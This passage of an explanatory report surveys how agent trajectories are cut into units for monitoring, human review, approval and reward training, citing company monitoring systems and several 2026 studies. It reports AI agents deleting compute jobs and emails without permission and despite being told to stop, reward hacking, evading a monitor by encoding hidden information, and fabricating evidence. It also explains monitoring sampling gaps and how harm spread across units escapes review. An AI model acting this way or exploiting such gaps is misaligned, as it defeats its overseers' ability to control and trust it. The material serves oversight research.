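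Reading the whole trajectory at once also lets a reviewer judge earlier steps in light of later ones. An action may look sensible until the agent undoes it or repeats the work. For this reason, *DENSE* (2026) has a model label every action in a single call.

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested whether this hindsight helps. Six models judged whether an action had helped an agent reach its goal, and saw either the run up to that action or the whole run. Seeing the whole run helped them recognize how early actions contributed to the goal. When asked whether the task would succeed, the models gave similar scores to all the actions in a run. Their scores differed more clearly when they were asked whether each action had helped. The actions came from successful runs, so the experiment doesn't show that hindsight helps reviewers find harmful actions.

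### What AI companies' monitors read

OpenAI gives the monitor for its internal coding agents the whole conversation, including everything the agent saw, its tool calls and its reasoning. When the company described the system, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking and covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The system sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Martin and Roger found that GPT-5.4 was one of the models that missed dangerous actions more often in long transcripts. OpenAI partly guards against such misses by running several monitors on each trajectory, including older models.

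Anthropic uses several units, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's document. In the table, "output" means a single response from the model.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
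| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A monitor that reads only the output covers roughly one step. It can catch a plainly harmful command or a stated intent to deceive, but it can't compare the response with the user's instructions. A monitor that also reads the prompt usually covers much more, because an agent's prompt normally contains the conversation so far. Its unit resembles the growing text that Martin and Roger tested, with a random sample of the possible stopping points.

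This overlap makes the sampling rates less restrictive than they look. If an action stays in the prompt for m calls, and the company samples each call independently with probability p, the chance that the monitor receives the action at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

At a sampling rate of 25%, ten calls that contain an action give a 94% chance that the monitor receives it at least once. At 0.2%, ten calls give only a 2% chance, and it takes about 346 calls to reach 50%. The summary estimates that about half of the tokens from agent software reach a prompt-and-output monitor at some point. But agents often shorten older parts of a long conversation, which may remove the action from later prompts. The monitor may also overlook an action it receives.

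Another stage filters out false alarms, and researchers then review about 50 trajectories a week by hand. The filter can discard correct alarms, so its quality matters as much as the choice of unit.

Gaps in coverage can matter more than either. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The report also describes an agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Automated monitoring did not cover the agent, so people learned of the problem from the missing jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this without a record. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company says it has expanded its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

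Outsiders can't tell from the published figures which company's approach finds more. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of these pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything its employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review. If companies used the same attacks and reported this share separately for each kind of monitor, outsiders could compare monitors that read single responses with monitors that read whole conversations.

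## Do people find more when actions are grouped for them?

Grouping an agent's actions makes a run easier for people to follow, but it doesn't reliably help them notice that something went wrong. A sensible-looking series of stages can even lead people to accept a wrong result. The studies so far are small, and most test whether people can recognize a failed task, not whether they can detect misconduct.

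### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Its interface groups actions under the steps of a plan. Each group has a summary, which users can expand to see the individual actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

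In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. The final result was wrong in:

- one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart
- five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers
- ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser contained only two items. Nine participants complained that the log was wordy, repetitive or poorly divided into meaningful pieces.

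The second study tested three shorter displays of finished runs. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display was a short paragraph justifying the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for the answer and the assumptions the agent had made. The full log remained available with all three. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages.

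| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

People caught the most errors with the specification and the fewest with the flowchart, which put the most emphasis on the agent's process. But each display was tested on different tasks, so the difference may be partly because some tasks were harder to check. People also spent about a third longer with the specification.

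For the third study, the researchers attached the requirements and assumptions to the full log, so clicking a requirement showed the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary interface. Half of the runs' answers were wrong.

| Result | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
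| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the reported averages for accuracy and confidence. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because people no longer rejected two correct answers. They caught errors faster with the new interface but didn't catch more of them, and they were more confident when they missed one.

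### What 12 participants can show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (average with new interface − average with ordinary interface) / standard deviation

J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters mainly in small samples. When people caught an error, the new interface saved them 41 seconds. The times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, so the uncorrected effect is −0.67, and the correction brings it to −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

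| Measure | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when catching an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The interval for accuracy runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so the study can't rule out either. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. The time and confidence intervals are approximate, because the calculation treats each judgment as if it came from a different person. If each participant tries both interfaces, a study needs roughly 34 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium effect.

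Twelve people are too few to rank the displays with any certainty, but several of them made the same mistake and explained their reasoning, which is enough to show how reviewers go wrong.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In the second study, six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same.

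The aquarium task shows how this can mislead. The stages might be "find daily prices", "find pass prices" and "calculate savings". These are the right steps, so a reader who compares them with their own approach will find nothing wrong. But the agent guessed a price in the first stage, and the stage's name describes only what the agent tried to do, not whether it succeeded.

Checking some of the work can give the same false reassurance. In the third study, participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents tested the code and looked at its output, but their checks didn't produce the evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

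The process still needs to be visible, because participants felt lost without it. One said of the specification that the "context is very torn apart". Participants went back to the original log eight times when using the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation display. Three participants had trouble orienting themselves in the citation display, and one noted that it could reverse the order of the steps. This participant wanted to see early errors first, because an early error makes everything after it suspect. Seeing the process also helped some participants find faults. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required.

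The third interface was designed to show both the process and the requirements. Participants cited a reasonable process less often when they accepted wrong answers, but their confidence still rose. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements contributed to the rise. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so requirements that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got check marks. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' own reports leave out most of their actions, so someone looking for misconduct would need a checklist based on recorded actions and results.

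### Displays that work better

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a graph of the process helped people considerably. Its tool, Trace2Flow, uses a language model to turn the record of a finished run into a graph. Each node is an operation, such as reading a file, and the links show how data passes between operations. Users can open a node to see its inputs and outputs.

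Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs with and without the graph. Without it, they had a chat window with the final output and a checklist of completed steps. The table shows how often they correctly judged that a task had failed.

| Error | Chat only | With graph |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and irrelevant articles sent to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| No separate sheet for nonfiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
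| Old customer reviews not filtered out | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Job applicant's fictional location accepted as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| All sessions | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

The graph and the flowchart probably produced different results partly because the types of error differed. The graph helped most with the articles, which visibly went down the wrong branches, and the missing sheet was also visible as a missing branch. The graph helped little with the applicant's location, which was a mistake inside a correctly placed step. The flowchart would have hidden the guessed aquarium price in much the same way. Wu and colleagues also compared their graph with a chat window that showed little detail, while the flowchart was compared with other detailed displays.

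Every run in the study contained an error, so a participant who always answered "failed" would have had a perfect score. The results therefore don't show whether the graph helped people distinguish good runs from bad ones or just made them more suspicious.

Accuracy also varied with how people used the graph. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they compared different sources, such as the user's request and the output, but in 1 of the 10 in which they checked only the output and neither of the 2 in which they checked only the graph. Participants chose how to review, so the more careful ones may have been more likely to compare sources. Still, the pattern suggests that an outline works best when people use it to find evidence.

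*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which divides a coding agent's run into cards, one for each subtask or sub-agent. Each card shows the actions as a chain of icons, with failed actions in red. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real runs, five with the cards and five with an ordinary text log. They got 95% right with the cards and 76% with the log, and took an average of 44 seconds with the cards and 100 with the log.

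This is good evidence that the cards help people find the answer to a specific question. An overseer often has a harder job, because nobody has told them what to ask. The red icons mark only the failures that the software recorded, so a price the agent guessed would not be marked, and some of the failures that are marked are harmless. In one of VibeTrace's example cases, a user opened three red icons. The first marked a temporary limit on web searches that didn't affect the result. The other two failures both happened because the agent lacked permission to write files.

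Another approach is to make people judge every step. *Annotrace*, the labeling tool described earlier, gives an example in which a group of agents answered a question correctly after eight wasted search cycles. One agent also concluded that a man was an actor, although it had described him as a software engineer in its reasoning. A reviewer who gave one verdict on the whole run would have called it a success. The tool matched all 235 units from an earlier project that had divided 40 runs by hand, and two language models using it agreed on 20 of 22 answers. Neither result shows whether people find more faults this way.

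### Approving actions during a run

All of these displays show finished runs. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that they also set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it work. To stop a harmful action, an overseer has to act before the run ends. The system can ask for approval of each action, of a plan or stage, or only of actions that are risky or hard to undo.

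Approving each action gives the overseer the most chances to object, but it takes time and people still approve many actions they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this by having 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. These seven actions are closer to misconduct than what the other studies tested, because the assistant took them on its own initiative.

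One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had flagged in advance, which included all seven that overstepped. A third group set rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each of these, they could allow it, forbid it or have the assistant ask every time.

| Method | Requests for approval | Overstepping actions blocked | Average time on rules and approvals |
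|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Approve flagged actions | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Set rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

Cutting the requests from 18 to 10 didn't seem to make people more careful. The rules worked worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about. Some requests sounded helpful. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport though the user hadn't asked it to, while 21% let it announce publicly that the user was traveling.

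Participants spent only about two minutes on these decisions, too little to show what happens to someone who approves actions all day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core weakness, because people who get used to the requests stop examining them. But nobody seems to have measured how quickly this happens. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) had to simulate the effect of fatigue and reports that no measured curve was known for people reviewing agents' actions.

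Asking users to confirm only risky actions saves their attention for the decisions that matter most. OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope. A narrower rule that covered only payments and deletions would have missed four of the seven overstepping actions in Yan's study, including reading bank transactions and private messages. Reading a message changes nothing in the account, but the user can't undo its disclosure to the agent's operator.

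Actions that are acceptable individually can be harmful together. *Oversight Has a Capacity* gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then uploads the file. If a reviewer is asked only about the upload, the request should include the earlier steps that show where the contents came from.

Approving a plan lets the overseer see how actions fit together. The best comparison of such strategies is *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which 48 people supervised agents on live websites. It tested four strategies that differed in how much the person delegated and how closely they stayed involved. The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than how well they could correct them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies,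 but people were not correspondingly better at intervening once a problem was visible.

A likely explanation is that reviewing a plan changes what the agent does, while intervening requires the person to recognize a problem as it happens. Chen and colleagues found that people's interventions depended partly on whether they could recognize that a risky moment called for a decision. Approving a plan therefore helps prevent problems, but the overseer still needs a clear signal when the agent reaches a risky step or departs from the plan.

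### Why approval needs an earlier boundary

An approval boundary has to come before the action's consequence. In the notation used earlier, someone approving action aᵢ can see the record only up to sᵢ₋₁, while someone reviewing it later can also see its result, sᵢ, and everything that followed. A boundary for later review can therefore come after the result, and often should, because the result shows what the action did.

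In the earlier data analysis example, an approval boundary has to come after step 4, just before the agent deletes the incomplete records. For later review, a boundary after step 5 is better because it keeps the deletion with the requirement it violates. The approval request can still show the two together by quoting the requirement beside the proposed deletion.

This rules out using some of the methods from earlier sections to place approval points. A changepoint detector that needs evidence from after a change will usually respond too late, and a language model that divides finished transcripts can't be used. An approval system has to rely on information available before the action, such as the proposed command, the files it would affect and the agent's plan. It may also have to examine the code that the command would run, because approving a script approves everything the script does.

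A unit can end later if its work is easy to undo. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied how often an agent should stop for someone to check its work. When people found an error, they typically traced it to its source, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. If an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of a 30-step task, it has to redo 28 steps if the check comes at the end, but only 8 if the check comes after step 10. But every check takes time, and one participant said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

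Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks where they should minimize the total expected time. In a test with 48 people, these checks reduced the average time to complete a task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. This result concerns efficiency and doesn't apply to actions the agent can't undo, such as an email it has already sent or a payment it can't reverse.

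Software outside the agent also has to enforce the approval boundary. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. The email program could have prevented this by holding each deletion until she approved it.

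## What changes when the units are scored for training?

When an overseer's verdict on a segment is also used as a training reward, a misjudgment affects more than that one run, because the agent learns to repeat whatever earned the reward. Segment boundaries also matter more, because they help determine which actions share the credit for a good score.

### Comparing short clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human preferences instead of a preset score. People watched two clips of an agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually in three to five seconds. A neural network learned from these choices to predict a reward for every step, and the agent learned to maximize the predicted reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour,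 a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips.

To learn from the choices, the network needs a rule that connects rewards for steps with preferences between clips. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. If R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in clip A, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

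For clips whose rewards sum to 3 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 0.88. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make people's actual choices as likely as possible. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.88 to 0.84.

Since the formula uses only the sums, a choice between two clips doesn't show which step made the difference. Shorter clips narrow this down but are harder to judge. In the robot tasks, single frames would have required many more comparisons to get the same results. The network learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip, and Christiano and colleagues tried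 to use the shortest clips in that range. Even so, an agent trained on human choices never got past the first level of the game Qbert, possibly because short clips of it are confusing.

Both clips in a pair also had the same length. Suppose a developer instead compared a whole subtask of 30 steps with one of 10, and the average reward per step was 0.1 in both. The sums would again be 3 and 1, so the formula would predict an 88% preference for the longer subtask just because it was longer. Anyone who uses segments of natural length has to correct for this.

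### A clip that ends too early

A sum of rewards covers only what happens inside the clip. Suppose a delivery robot is five squares from its destination. It loses 2 points for each square it moves and 1 for each step it waits, and it gains 20 for arriving. In one three-step clip the robot moves three squares closer, and in another it waits. The sums are −6 and −3, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the waiting robot 95% of the time. Most people would surely prefer the robot that is getting closer to its destination.

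Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the sum inside a clip its partial return. They propose that people judge clips by regret instead, meaning how far the behavior falls short of the best possible. When every action has a predictable result,

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the most reward the robot could still earn from a given situation. In the example, V is 10 at five squares away and 16 at two squares away.

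| Clip | Partial return | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves closer | −6 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| Waits | −3 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

With negative regret in place of the sums, the same formula predicts a 95% preference for the robot that moves.

In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends before the crash. A second clip shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the partial-return model, which adds up the rewards within each clip, scores the first one higher. Ending a unit just before the harm can therefore make reckless behavior score better than careful behavior.

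To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a grid, including what each move cost or earned. They then collected 1,812 choices between pairs of clips from 50 people. They measured each model's average log loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what people chose. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicts people's choices better than partial return does, but neither model predicts them well. The regret model also assumes that people can recognize the best behavior, which is less likely in an unfamiliar task.

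The choice of preference model can affect which goal an agent learns. Adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change partial-return comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can reverse the agent's goal. An agent that loses a point per step does best by reaching its destination quickly, while one that gains a point per step can do better by never arriving. Comparisons based on regret can distinguish these two cases. In the delivery game, both models led to near-optimal behavior when there were enough human choices to learn from, but the regret model did so more often when there were few. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up, examines the case where people judge by regret but the software assumes partial return. The software then learns how each action compares with the best available one and treats that comparison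 as a reward.

People can also be wrong about the future. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) adds the future reward that a person expects to a clip's partial return. When two clips start in the same situation and the person's expectations are correct, this predicts the same choice as regret. A system that took the person's choices at face value would reward clips for looking promising, but the paper shows that an agent can in principle still infer people's goals when their expectations are mistaken.

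### When models compare the clips

Models can replace people as the judges. In *PRIMT*, a vision-language model compares still frames from two robot trajectories and judges which trajectory is better. *PRIMT* usually selects 10 to 20 frames per trajectory: the first and last frames, and those where the robot almost stops, where its path departs sharply from a smoothed version, or where PELT finds a changepoint. A language model separately compares the recorded numbers, and a set of weighted rules combines the two verdicts.

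The two judges miss different things. When two robots tried to open a door, the vision-language model detected that one had grasped the hinge side instead of the handle, which the language model missed. In another pair, only the language model detected that one robot had hesitated and drifted backward.

No experiment isolates the contribution of the changepoints. The ablations removed several other parts of the system one at a time but always kept the same method of choosing frames. *PRIMT* trained better robots than a baseline that used only a vision-language model, but both used the same frames, so the advantage must come from something other than the choice of frames.

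They tested a way to find out which steps deserve the credit. Once a trajectory has won a comparison, a language model edits a few of its steps to make it worse, for example by adding a pause before a grasp. It uses the selected frames as a guide to where to edit. The reward network then learns to give different rewards at the edited steps and similar rewards everywhere else. On a task of picking up an object and moving it to a target, the learned rewards matched the true ones much better with the edited trajectories (R² of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect fit) than without them (0.34).

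### Rewards for steps, subgoals and phases

A language-model agent often gets a single reward at the end of a task, so it is hard to tell which of several hundred steps helped. Researchers have tried adding rewards for units of three sizes.

*AgentPRM* (2025) scores single steps on "promise" and "progress". Promise is the expected chance that the agent will eventually succeed after taking an action in a given situation, and progress concerns how successive steps build on one another. An agent can therefore get credit for a useful step in a run that later fails. However, any flaw in how the task defines success also makes the score flawed. For example, if success means passing a test, a step that disables the test would score high on promise.

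Subgoals are the unit in Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*. The agent names a subgoal, judges after each action whether it has finished, and then names another. Every step receives the reward for the whole task, minus penalties for four kinds of error:

- The subgoal mentions an object that isn't there.
- The run succeeds, but this subgoal ended with a sign of failure, such as the message "Nothing happens".
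- The agent repeats an action under the same subgoal and gets the same result.
- The output has the wrong format.

Diao and colleagues chose fixed rules that penalize only clear errors, partly to reduce the risk of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behavior its designers don't want. Since finishing a subgoal earns no bonus, the agent has no direct incentive to invent easy ones. But the agent decides where each subgoal begins and ends, and the penalty for repeating an action applies only within one subgoal. An agent stuck in a loop could avoid the penalty by declaring a new subgoal and trying the same action again.

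*Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou et al., 2026) uses longer phases to train a small coding model for tasks that take hours. After each run, a larger language model divides the record into phases. It is told to place a boundary wherever the agent's main goal, approach or kind of work undergoes a major change. It also summarizes what the agent did in each phase and what the result was. A judge then reads each summary and decides whether the phase contains an exceptionally valuable operation, such as finding and fixing an important hidden bug. If any phase in the second half of the run contains one, the whole run earns a bonus of 0.5, on top of 1 point if the final code passes every test.

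The table shows scores on two sets of difficult computing tasks. The full method also trains on chains of tasks and on example runs from several kinds of agent software.

| Training | FrontierSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method, no bonus | 22.7 | 51.3 |
| Basic method with bonus | 24.6 | 54.4 |
| Full method, bonus of 0.2 | 24.7 | 55.8 |
| Full method, bonus of 0.5 | 26.4 | 57.2 |
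| Full method, bonus of 0.8 | 24.1 | 55.3 |

The bonus raised both scores, but FrontierSWE has only 17 tasks, so the 1.9-point gain there equals about a third of a task. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 equals fewer than three of its 89 tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the largest bonus did worse because it made correctness matter less. They don't compare phases against pieces of equal length, so it isn't clear that the phase boundaries contributed anything.

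The bonus probably matters most when a task is too hard for the agent. Training compares eight attempts at the same task and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all eight fail, the test results don't distinguish between them. If two of the eight earn the bonus, the average reward is 0.125 and those two are well above it, so training reinforces them based only on a judge's opinion of a summary.

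Some cuts in training serve only to fit a long run into the model's memory. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) divided long example runs into overlapping pieces to train a model to reproduce research papers. Each piece begins with the task and the part in which the agent reads the paper, so the goal is always in the model's input. This stage of training raised the score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing papers, from 38.6 to 55.9. Most of the gain may come from the examples, which a stronger model produced, rather than from the cutting.

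### Learning to look finished

Agents tend to exploit weaknesses in whatever scores them. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected human comparisons only at the start of training, and an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helps, because people then see the odd behavior and can mark it down.

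A reward for good segments gives an agent a reason to produce segments that look good. An agent trained with Marathoner's bonus could save an important fix for the second half of the run. It could also leave a bug in place early on and claim to discover it later, or describe routine work as a breakthrough. The prompts guard against some of this by telling the summarizer not to credit achievements that the record doesn't support, and the judge to withhold credit when the evidence is ambiguous. But the judge sees one summary at a time, so it can't tell that the agent created the bug it fixed. *Marathoner* reports no check for such behavior.

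The risk is greatest on tasks the agent can't solve. CodeTracer notes that agents often fabricated evidence on such tasks. The bonus may also be the only signal on these tasks. A developer could reduce the risk by having the judge check each claimed result against the original log and having people review a sample of the runs that earned a bonus.

### Limiting how far credit can travel

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, deal with schemes that take more than one step. They call these multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are necessary for the high reward and neither is enough alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such schemes because an early action gets credit for later rewards. It chooses action aᵢ to maximize

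rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops all the later terms and instead maximizes

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in the future. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

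In the main experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Valid, correct tests earned a reward even if they were too easy. Suppose any correct tests earn 1, and the code then earns 1 with easy tests but 0.6 with thorough ones. With γ = 1, ordinary training credits easy tests with 2 and thorough tests with 1.6, so the agent learns to write easy ones. Under MONA, both kinds earn 1 at the first step, plus the overseer's approval. If that approval is worth 0.5 for thorough tests and 0.1 for easy ones, thorough tests score higher, at 1.5 to 1.1.

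The results followed this pattern. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote much better code. Farquhar and colleagues also found that MONA prevented multi-step hacking in two other settings. In one, a model that reviewed loan applications could secretly encode the applicant's nationality to get past a monitor. In the other, an agent in a simple grid world could block a camera and collect a reward twice. These experiments concern misbehavior more directly than most tests of segmentation do, but the two with language models had only two steps per episode.

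MONA's protection depends on where a step ends. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. If a developer scored the tests and the code together as one segment, easy tests would again raise the agent's reward, and the overseer would have to notice them. Marathoner's bonus has this problem on a larger scale because it applies to the whole run. It reinforces an early bug along with the late fix, whereas MONA would not credit the bug for anything that came later.

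The overseer also has to base approval on foresight, without using the action's actual results. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step hacking could return. This requirement seems to rule out scores like AgentPRM's, which estimate how often an action leads to success. It also makes the overseer's job harder, because people can't always recognize the best behavior, as Knox and colleagues point out. MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

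The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who shared their first impression would have trained the program not to make the move. For this reason, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited, and proposed it for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities.

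## What does review unit by unit fail to see?

A well-placed boundary can keep an action in the same unit as the evidence against it. But some faults are too spread out to fit in any unit small enough to review, so an overseer can judge each unit correctly and still reach the wrong verdict on the whole run.

### When verdicts on the parts are enough

Suppose a user gives an agent $1,000 to spend in total, and reviewers approve any unit in which the agent spends $200 or less. If the agent makes ten purchases of $150, each in a separate unit, the reviewers approve all ten, although the agent has spent $1,500. The run would pass even under GUIDE's strict rule, which requires every segment to pass.

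Let v(uⱼ) be the verdict on unit j and V(τ) the correct verdict on the whole trajectory. Reviewing units separately is enough only if there is a rule g such that

V(τ) = g(v(u₁), v(u₂), …, v(uₖ))

for every trajectory the overseer might have to judge. Two trajectories with the same unit verdicts but different correct verdicts on the whole prove that no such rule exists. Here, ten purchases of $90 provide the second trajectory. They also earn ten approvals, but they cost $900, which is within the budget. Any rule that passes the cheaper run has to pass the expensive one too.

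Reviewers can sometimes fix this by reporting more than a verdict. If each reviewer also reported the amount spent, a running total would reach $1,050 at the seventh purchase and reveal the breach. This works because reviewers know in advance that the amount matters. Often they don't know which detail of a unit will matter later, and an agent or user can deliberately spread harmful work over steps that each look harmless.

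### When the cause is in another unit

If units are L steps long and their boundaries are placed without regard to what the agent is doing, the chance that a boundary separates two steps d apart is d/L, or 100% if d is at least L. With units of ten steps, a boundary separates an action from a cause three steps earlier 30% of the time.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how far back the causes of an agent's actions lie. In 1,351 trajectories, the researchers labeled the one earlier component that best explains a chosen action. A component could be an instruction, a stored memory, or a tool call with its result. In one example, an instruction in the agent's memory led it to disclose banking records, with other tool operations in between. Of 531 unsafe actions, 342 had at least one component between the cause and the action. The longest distance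 was 17 components for unsafe actions and 23 for refusals.

Causes further from the action were also harder to identify. One method removed each earlier component in turn and measured how much less likely the action became. For unsafe actions, it ranked the labeled cause first in 85% of cases when the cause came immediately before the action, but in only 37% when it was further back. Language models helped produce the labels, and some actions have more than one plausible cause, so some of the method's apparent errors may be reasonable answers.

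Most of these distances are short. In each of the three sources of unsafe actions, about nine in ten causes lay within seven components of the unsafe action. But the trajectories were short too, with averages of 9 to 22 components across the three sources. In the failed multi-agent runs described in the first section, the gap between fault and symptom was typically two-thirds of the run's length. In a run of several hundred steps, a gap that long would put the symptom far outside any small unit containing the fault.

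The last unit of a failed run may show nothing wrong. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in coding, computer use and science, mostly to understand task failure. The final step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed coding and computer-use runs.

A unit full of errors may not contain the mistake that caused them. In coding runs, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer-use runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. When a language model classified each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one, the share classified as new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. An overseer who opened the unit with the most visible errors would therefore often be looking at the consequences of earlier mistakes.

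About 43% of failed runs had no single turning point, because the failure built up gradually. As with the ten purchases, no one unit explains the outcome of these runs.

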